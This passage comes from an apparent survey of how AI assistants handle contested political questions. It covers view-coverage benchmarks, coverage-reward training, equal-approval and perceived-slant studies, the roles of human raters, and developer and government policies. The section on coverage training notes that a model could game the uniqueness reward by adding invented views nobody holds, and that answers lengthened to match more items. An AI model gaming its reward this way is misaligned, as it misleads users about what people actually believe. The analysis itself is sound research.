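These older models covered about two in five views overall and fewer on politics. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six groups. The exception, o4-mini, covered two, including the 61% of participants who wanted stricter laws. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may agree with each other but disagree about whether an answer represents them, which would make an average rating of 4 hard to reach.

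The unweighted scores depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided opinion. About 60 people answered each question, but the method sorted them into 17 groups on defunding the police and 19 on firing government workers. On a question about Russia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight groups, and those four contained 6.8% of the participants, or about four people. A "view" in this benchmark can therefore be one person's voting pattern. The weighted scores avoid this problem, but they hardly penalize a model for leaving out a real minority.

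The researchers tested three later models by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, so newer models were not clearly better. The predictions are rough, since the same method overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10.

### Training for coverage

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular Pluralism* that telling a model to include diverse views often produced a rigid template of "on one hand" and "on the other". They instead had a larger model summarize comments from six small models, each trained on news or social media from a different part of the political spectrum.

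Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to do this without special instructions. Their reward for each answer is the sum of three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

A program calculates coverage by matching each view in the answer to at most one view on a reference list, so that one vague sentence can't count several times. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's views that differ from each other. The table compares the trained model with others on two tests. The researchers' own test estimates, out of 100, how fully an answer expresses the reference views. The other test is an adapted version of Poole-Dayan's benchmark that uses an AI judge.

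| Model | Researchers' own test | Adapted benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B after coverage training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training raised the small model's score by 73% on the researchers' test but by 27% on the adapted benchmark, where GPT-5.4 stayed slightly ahead. Part of the larger gain may come from learning how the reference views are usually phrased. Another model wrote those views and people only reviewed them, so they may not accurately reflect what the public thinks.

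When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training, because a longer answer had more chances to match something on the list. With the reward, length leveled off and coverage was about the same. However, the uniqueness reward doesn't check whether anyone holds a view. Inventing every view would forfeit the coverage reward, but once a model has matched the views on the list, it can add distinct views that nobody holds without losing any reward.

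### Equal approval from each side

An answer can include every view and still present one of them badly. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a test to detect this. Researchers survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether the answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include others too. The best answer has equal approval from both sides, at the highest level possible. For example, if one answer on rent control is approved by 80% of one side and 40% of the other, a second by 65% of each side, and a third by 50% of each, the second is best.

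Equal approval adapts Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in a way that all the main participants accept. Stray prefers it to training an assistant never to change anyone's mind, because such an assistant would have to hide good arguments. Under equal approval, an assistant can change people's minds as long as both sides think its presentation was fair.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried the test on 20 American issues with 7,434 participants. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, many of them angry or one-sided, and collected five models' default answers. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about tradeoffs. Participants rated their approval on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means "strongly agree".

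| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Compared with GPT-5.4's default, the balanced answer's approval was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. Approval of Grok's default was about as even across the two sides but lower on both, which is why the test requires the highest equal approval and not just equality. When people read a balanced answer instead of one that agreed with them, their approval fell surprisingly little, by less than 10% on average, and their rating of the answer's fairness fell by 2% or less.

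This is the best evidence so far that a range-of-views answer can satisfy people who disagree, but some cases were harder than the average suggests. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Some people object to any mention of the other side, and one participant wrote that school vouchers don't have two sides. The experiment also gave every issue exactly two sides, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six groups on gun control alone.

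Another weakness of equal approval is that it rewards a side for being hard to please. If one side starts to disapprove of everything except its own position, the answers that both sides approve of equally will shift toward that position. A developer who trained a model on these surveys would have to watch for organized groups that rate answers strategically.

### Perceived slant

A simpler test is to ask people which party an answer seems to favor. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) describes such a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. More than 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and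 xAI's had the second strongest.

A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced a case for abolishing the death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. When researchers told models to be neutral, a Google model produced strong arguments for both sides. People found the neutral answers less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them.

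Covering a range of views and seeming neutral don't always go together. A vague answer may seem neutral while representing nobody. Of the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, o4-mini covered the most views on political questions, but Westwood's participants had rated it one of the most slanted. Across the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality), though with so few models this could easily be chance. Hall also cautions that an accurate answer may not seem neutral, so a developer who trained only to reduce perceived slant might blur facts that one party dislikes.

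### Deciding which views are reasonable

Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt Sorensen's definition of a reasonable answer as one supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with. The second criterion would count popular errors as reasonable, such as a widespread false belief about a vaccine. The definition works much better for questions of value than for questions of fact, where the evidence has to limit which answers count as reasonable to avoid false balance.

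Stray is more permissive. He would usually leave the flat-Earth view out of an answer about the planet's shape, but he would give its best arguments to a user who believes it, since ignoring the user's view would be disrespectful. This is reasonable if the assistant also says plainly that the Earth is round. Stray and colleagues expect that equal approval will itself favor accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They haven't tested this, and it seems doubtful when one side sincerely believes something false and would mark down any answer that corrected it.

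The model can also narrow the range of views without anyone intending it. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most would not or could not argue for positions that were authoritarian, or both economically right-wing and socially liberal, but they would argue for views further left than their own. Newer Llama models covered more of the political map than older ones, up to about half of it. According to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models also cover fewer views when they have information about the user's beliefs. Developers should therefore test coverage with prompts that reveal the user's politics, as real conversations often do.

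### Small groups and the length of the answer

An answer has room for only a few views, so some groups will be too small to include. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from research on fair representation. If an answer has room for k views and the public has n people, the answer should include the view of every like-minded group of at least n ÷ k people. With room for four views, a group needs at least a quarter of the public to be guaranteed a place. Stray thinks a test of fairness can handle perhaps three to five groups, which would leave any group smaller than a fifth of the public without a guarantee.

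When a policy affects a small group most, an assistant should include that group's views because of what the group stands to lose, even if few people belong to it. If a city plans to close streets to cars, people with limited mobility may be a small part of the public, but an answer that left out their concerns would be a bad guide to the decision. The range of views also depends on which population is considered, since a view can be marginal in a country and common in one region or religion. Wu and Bodhwani found four qualifying studies of range-of-views answers, and none defined the range separately for a country or a subgroup.

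When a model gives two views equal space, users can think opinion is evenly split even if the real split is 90–10. Stating the percentages helps correct that impression without removing the minority's argument. But percentages may lead some users to treat a view's popularity as a reason to believe it, and models' own estimates of opinion are often out of date. A sensible compromise is to explain each view on its merits and give percentages only from a named poll, with its date and the population surveyed.

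An answer that includes too many views stops being useful. At 60 words per view, an answer with four views takes 240 words, and one that covered all 19 groups on firing government workers would take 1,140. Few users would finish it, and many of the views would differ only in detail. Poole-Dayan's score does not directly penalize length or invented views. Stray and colleagues criticize it on the grounds that it always improves as an answer adds perspectives, which is slightly too strong because people might feel less well represented when their view is one of 19.

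The balanced answers that did well in Stray's experiment had only two short paragraphs and a closing sentence, yet participants praised them for clarity and conciseness less often than the default answers. For most questions, an assistant could give the two to four main positions with the best reason for each, mention that others exist, and expand on any of them if the user asks. Someone who just wants to know when a wealth tax bill comes to a vote needs only the date.

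## Who has the authority to choose

Whether a model reflects public opinion, corrects it, abstains or sets out the range of views, someone has to make further decisions, such as which population to reflect, what counts as an error or which positions to include. Developers currently make nearly all of these decisions, partly by writing rules and partly through the people they pay to rate answers. It is often unclear whether these raters are supposed to be applying company policy, providing evidence or voting.

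### Three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates these roles by asking what a model's designers should do when they disagree with the raters. If raters only extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, the designers can overrule them freely. If raters supply evidence, the designers have a reason to change their minds. If raters have authority, the designers should comply even if they are still convinced the raters are wrong, because the raters represent the public.

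Suppose a user asks whether their country should have a wealth tax, and raters compare a reply that argues for the tax with one that explains both sides. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to this case. It separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views, because the two call for different raters.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to treat a 60–40 split |
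|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which reply better fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | The minority is probably mistaken |
| Evidence about facts | Tax specialists | Given what you know, is the revenue figure right? | See whether raters agree | The majority is probably right |
| Evidence about public views | A representative sample | Would most people here find this reply one-sided? | Agreement is no test, since people differ | The split is itself the finding |
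| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to argue for the tax? | Agreement is no test here either | Usually the majority decides, but this needs a moral argument |

Suppose a company's policy is to take no side on the tax, but 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply in favor of it. If the raters' job was to apply the designers' judgment, those 60 misapplied the policy and the company can discard their ratings. If the ratings are evidence about the public, they show that most people like the reply, and the company still has to decide what to do about that. The company has to follow the vote, and train an assistant that argues for the tax, only if the raters have the authority to choose.

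Developers have trained models on human feedback in much the same way, but with different roles in mind for the raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally passed over applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes the OpenAI project as extension and the Anthropic one as evidence.

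Neither company kept its raters to one role. Anthropic's staff discussed hard cases with raters in a chat channel, which made the judgments the company was paying for less independent. OpenAI told raters to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harm to use. One rater might apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third the standards of their town. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

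Some roles can be combined. Jurors, for example, can have authority both because they tend to reach the right verdict and because a court chose them at random. But a company can't coherently claim that its raters speak for the public if it removes those who disagree with its staff, because the raters' authority would depend on their independence.

### Whether a random sample could have authority

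Coyne accepts that a single rater has no authority over anyone, but he claims that a randomly chosen, representative group could have some, as a sort of "mini-legislature", provided the company consents. He draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lot.

The jury comparison helps most where a question has a right answer. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But if a popular misconception makes each rater right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a wealth tax is fair, because no independent standard defines a right answer. On such questions, any authority the raters have must come from how the company chose them and how they reached their decision.

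Ordinary rating falls well short of a jury in how people are chosen and how they decide. Raters usually volunteer for paid work, so they aren't a random sample of any public. Jurors hear both sides, deliberate and know that their verdict will bind someone, while a rater typically compares replies alone. Groups of raters can also be too small. If 60% of a public prefers one reply and a company asks five randomly chosen people, most of the five will prefer the other reply 32% of the time. Pooling thousands of comparisons reduces this error, but it produces a statistical estimate rather than a group's decision.

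Another weakness is that the raters' authority depends on the company's consent. Coyne compares the raters to an independent agency, which a government creates and then leaves alone, but a statute usually protects such an agency. If a company can dissolve its panel after an unwelcome decision, the panel is only advisory. To give it anything like authority, the company would need to commit itself in advance, publicly and preferably by contract.

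Users are affected too, and most of them never agreed to the arrangement. A sample of Americans has no obvious standing to decide what an assistant tells Kenyans about taxation. Drawing a separate sample in each country would solve that problem, but minorities within a country could still be outvoted. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. A religious minority that loses on every question about family and sex gains little from being included in the sample.

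A random sample of people could plausibly have the authority to set a general policy, such as whether assistants should take sides on taxation, if they had time to hear the arguments and the company had promised to follow their decision. It is much harder to see how thousands of quick choices between replies could give raters the same authority. A rater who prefers a reply in favor of a tax may just agree with it, and might still vote against letting an assistant campaign for the tax.

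### What the ratings measure

In every role, the ratings have to express a judgment the rater actually holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, often forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

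The researchers looked for this in training data by finding people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. In PRISM, one rater scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request with much the same content. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

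Those examples are the extremes. On the same three pairs, 70.8% of ratings differed by 15 points or less, and inconsistent views about greetings matter little. In a less extreme case that is more relevant to politics, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If many raters waver like this, whether training rewards abstention will depend on whether the wording happens to seem balanced or evasive.

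Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. The higher scores could also come from raters who score nearly everything close to 100. Such raters look very consistent even if they haven't thought much about any prompt, so filtering for consistency could favor them over careful raters. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better model.

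Inconsistency matters least when raters extend the designers' judgment, because the designers can check the ratings against their own. It matters more when the ratings are used as evidence, since random errors average out over many raters but a shared reaction to wording does not. Inconsistent ratings could in principle still have authority, just as an election binds people even though some voters would have chosen differently a week later. But unlike voters, raters often don't know what they are deciding.

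The company also influences the ratings through its instructions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as both survey research and content moderation. It is poor survey research because developers rarely define the population they are sampling, and they filter out or collapse disagreement. The moderation is hard to scrutinize because its rules end up inside the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that interface design also affects the preferences people report.

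Outsiders can rarely check any of this. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's technical reports and product documents from 2017 onward and concluded that they disclose too little for anyone to judge how well the company's models handle competing values. Openly released models are not much better. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, none comes with complete human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

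### Different choosers for different questions

Since no single role for raters suits every judgment, Coyne advises developers to split ratings into dimensions, with different raters and instructions for each. The company could decide matters of style, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. People with relevant knowledge would check a medication dose. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on a community's standards, so a representative sample would provide evidence of those standards. For political controversies, Coyne recommends giving a representative group the authority to decide.

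Coyne's advice to rate aspects separately is good for the wealth tax reply, which has a tone, some figures and possibly a stance. A single overall rating mixes these, so a rater who likes the stance may reward a reply with a wrong revenue figure. Coyne also cites experiments in which models trained better on ratings of separate aspects than on overall ratings. Separate ratings cost more, but developers already spend heavily on post-training.

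Somebody still has to decide how much each dimension counts. If specialists prefer a reply for its accuracy and the public panel finds it one-sided, the training process needs a rule for combining the two judgments. Coyne answers that any single score already contains such a rule, unstated, and that designers can ask whether the rule itself should follow their own judgment, evidence or an authority. That is fair, but the questioning has to end somewhere, and in practice the developer makes the final decision.

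Somebody also has to decide which dimension a question belongs to, and Coyne's example shows how hard that is. He asks whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, and he leaves this decision to a representative group because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Yet he accepts that the election has a factual answer, and elsewhere he says that evidence should determine factual accuracy. If the group voted for silence, the assistant would withhold a fact because enough people dispute it. It would be better to let the official results settle who won, and ask the group about matters they can't settle, such as whether an assistant should ever recommend a candidate.

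### What developers publish

The two companies with the most detailed public rules have similar policies for contested political questions. By default, their assistants set out a range of views without giving their own opinion, but they will argue for one side if the user asks.

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by who can change them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that objectivity is a default that users can change only by asking explicitly. A user can therefore request a one-sided speech, but the assistant shouldn't drift toward their politics because of hints in the conversation. OpenAI also promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the latest update, in August 2026, included clarifications on how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, and correcting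 a false premise is an override on factual grounds.

Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* (2026) describes a principle in Claude's constitution that the model should treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor, to help people reach their own conclusions. Anthropic teaches this through character training, which rewards replies that show the traits the company wants. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people to read and debate. A general principle such as equal rigor leaves more to the model's judgment than a specific rule does, and is harder for an outsider to test.

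No one outside the company has a vote in either case, though OpenAI spreads the decision over more employees. Anyone there can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

Both companies also test their models for political bias, and each test assumes a view of neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. According to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The summary also reports that the GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that the most common kinds of bias included giving personal opinions, covering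 the two sides unequally and escalating the user's charged language. Because the test counts giving a personal opinion as bias, an assistant that perfectly reflected public opinion would do badly on it.

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the replies. A model that argues equally well for both sides should pass, but it would score poorly on *VAL-Bench*, which rewards keeping to one position.

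Graders can differ on whether abstention counts as neutral. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade even-handedness, then had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked. Claude rated such pairs lower. An even-handedness score therefore depends partly on how the grader treats neutral but unhelpful replies.

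Publishing the rules lets other people hold a company to them. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 84% for following Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 an average of 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. But such an audit can only show whether a model follows its developer's rules, not whether the developer had the right to write them.

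### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic tried giving the public some say in a chatbot's principles. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. The company later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model.

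Coyne sees this design as a mixture of authority and evidence, since a representative body chooses the principles and a model then works out what they mean in particular cases. The second step gives the model, and whoever trained it, a good deal of influence. If the public votes for "balanced" answers, for example, the model still has to determine whether a reply about vaccines should give equal space to people who reject them.

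For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by how well they followed OpenAI's Model Spec, and it agreed with people about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of replies, the 80% should be compared with the 50% that a random ranking would get. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the subjects where it matters most who decides.

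Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some of the adopted changes appeared in the September 2025 Spec. The participants saw only prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and they did not get to check whether the final proposals expressed what they meant.

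In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public preferences but had no authority. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision, because people ranking replies to specific prompts may not consider broader social risks, such as mass political persuasion. The company was also open about the limits of the process. Coyne worries about companies that advertise public control but keep the real decisions, so that responsibility for harm seems to shift to people who never had any power. OpenAI could accurately say that a thousand people helped it find problems in its rules, but not that the public wrote them.

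*Chain of Alignment* takes its goals from the public and its rules from experts, which fits Coyne's scheme. In a trial on mental health questions, the process produced goals that about 96% of Americans supported, and mental health experts then wrote the rules. Each group had a claim to its role, since the public has standing to say what an assistant is for and clinicians know what helps a person in distress.

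Politics is harder to divide in this way. Mental health has experts on what works, but no profession has expertise in which arguments about a wealth tax should come first. Goals that 96% of people support may also be too vague to settle any question about abortion. The method looks more promising for goals about how the assistant should behave. Most people might agree, for example, that the assistant should help users understand the other side's case well enough to explain it, and researchers could test which replies achieve that.

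### What governments require

Governments have a stronger claim to speak for the public than companies do, and some have begun to use it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts the language models that US federal agencies may buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as usage policies and model descriptions.

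As written, this policy is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already say they do. Under the policy, models should override their training data on facts and stay out of ideological questions, and developers should disclose where their models don't stay out. But the order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left, and it gives no matching example from the right. An agency could still apply the rule evenly. If it treated a slant toward racial diversity as a breach and a slant toward nationalism as acceptable, it would be promoting an ideology while claiming to be neutral.

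The order covers only what the government buys, and a company can decline to sell. It probably affects consumer products too, because companies tend to build them on the same models as their government products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its work on even-handedness as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been reporting bias assessments since February of that year, so the order can't have been the original reason for them.

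China's rules apply to services offered to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, which contain the "core socialist values" requirement, also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Under a technical standard issued in 2024 for testing compliance, a model should refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another. The second set includes some questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by having the model avoid those subjects altogether. The policy requires models to override opinions in their training data with state-approved answers and to stay silent on some questions.

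An elected government has a mandate that China's lacks, but all governments have a conflict of interest in deciding what counts as a neutral answer. People use assistants to find out whether their government is doing a good job, so a government that defines neutrality on that question is partly judging itself. Winning an election doesn't give it the right to do this, because voters need independent information to make a meaningful choice at the next one.

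### What makes a chooser legitimate

The authority needed to choose depends on the decision. Correcting a false claim about a vaccine requires good evidence but hardly any mandate, because the claim is false no matter who corrects it. Persuading millions of people to support a wealth tax would require a mandate that no developer, panel of raters or government agency has. Explaining both sides by default requires less of a mandate, because users can still reach either conclusion. Whoever sets that default still exercises power by deciding which questions are open and which arguments to include.

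For those smaller decisions, a company can argue that its users consent, because they can switch to another assistant. This argument is weak if the alternatives have similar leanings, and it fails for a slant that users can't see. Consent therefore depends on published rules and outside tests that show users how a model leans. Companies can also be sued and criticized for what their products do, which is a reason to leave final responsibility with them even when they consult other people.

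Users have the clearest claim to authority over their own conversations. Someone who asks for the best case against a wealth tax has chosen the slant and knows it is there. That authority doesn't extend to the answers other users receive, so it can't determine how the model should respond by default.

A representative panel would have the best claim to decide the default on contested questions, but so far no major developer has given one a binding vote. A developer could start smaller by letting a random sample of users hear the arguments and decide which political questions its assistant should treat as open. The developer could still reject the decision, but it would promise beforehand to publish it and give reasons for any part it doesn't follow.
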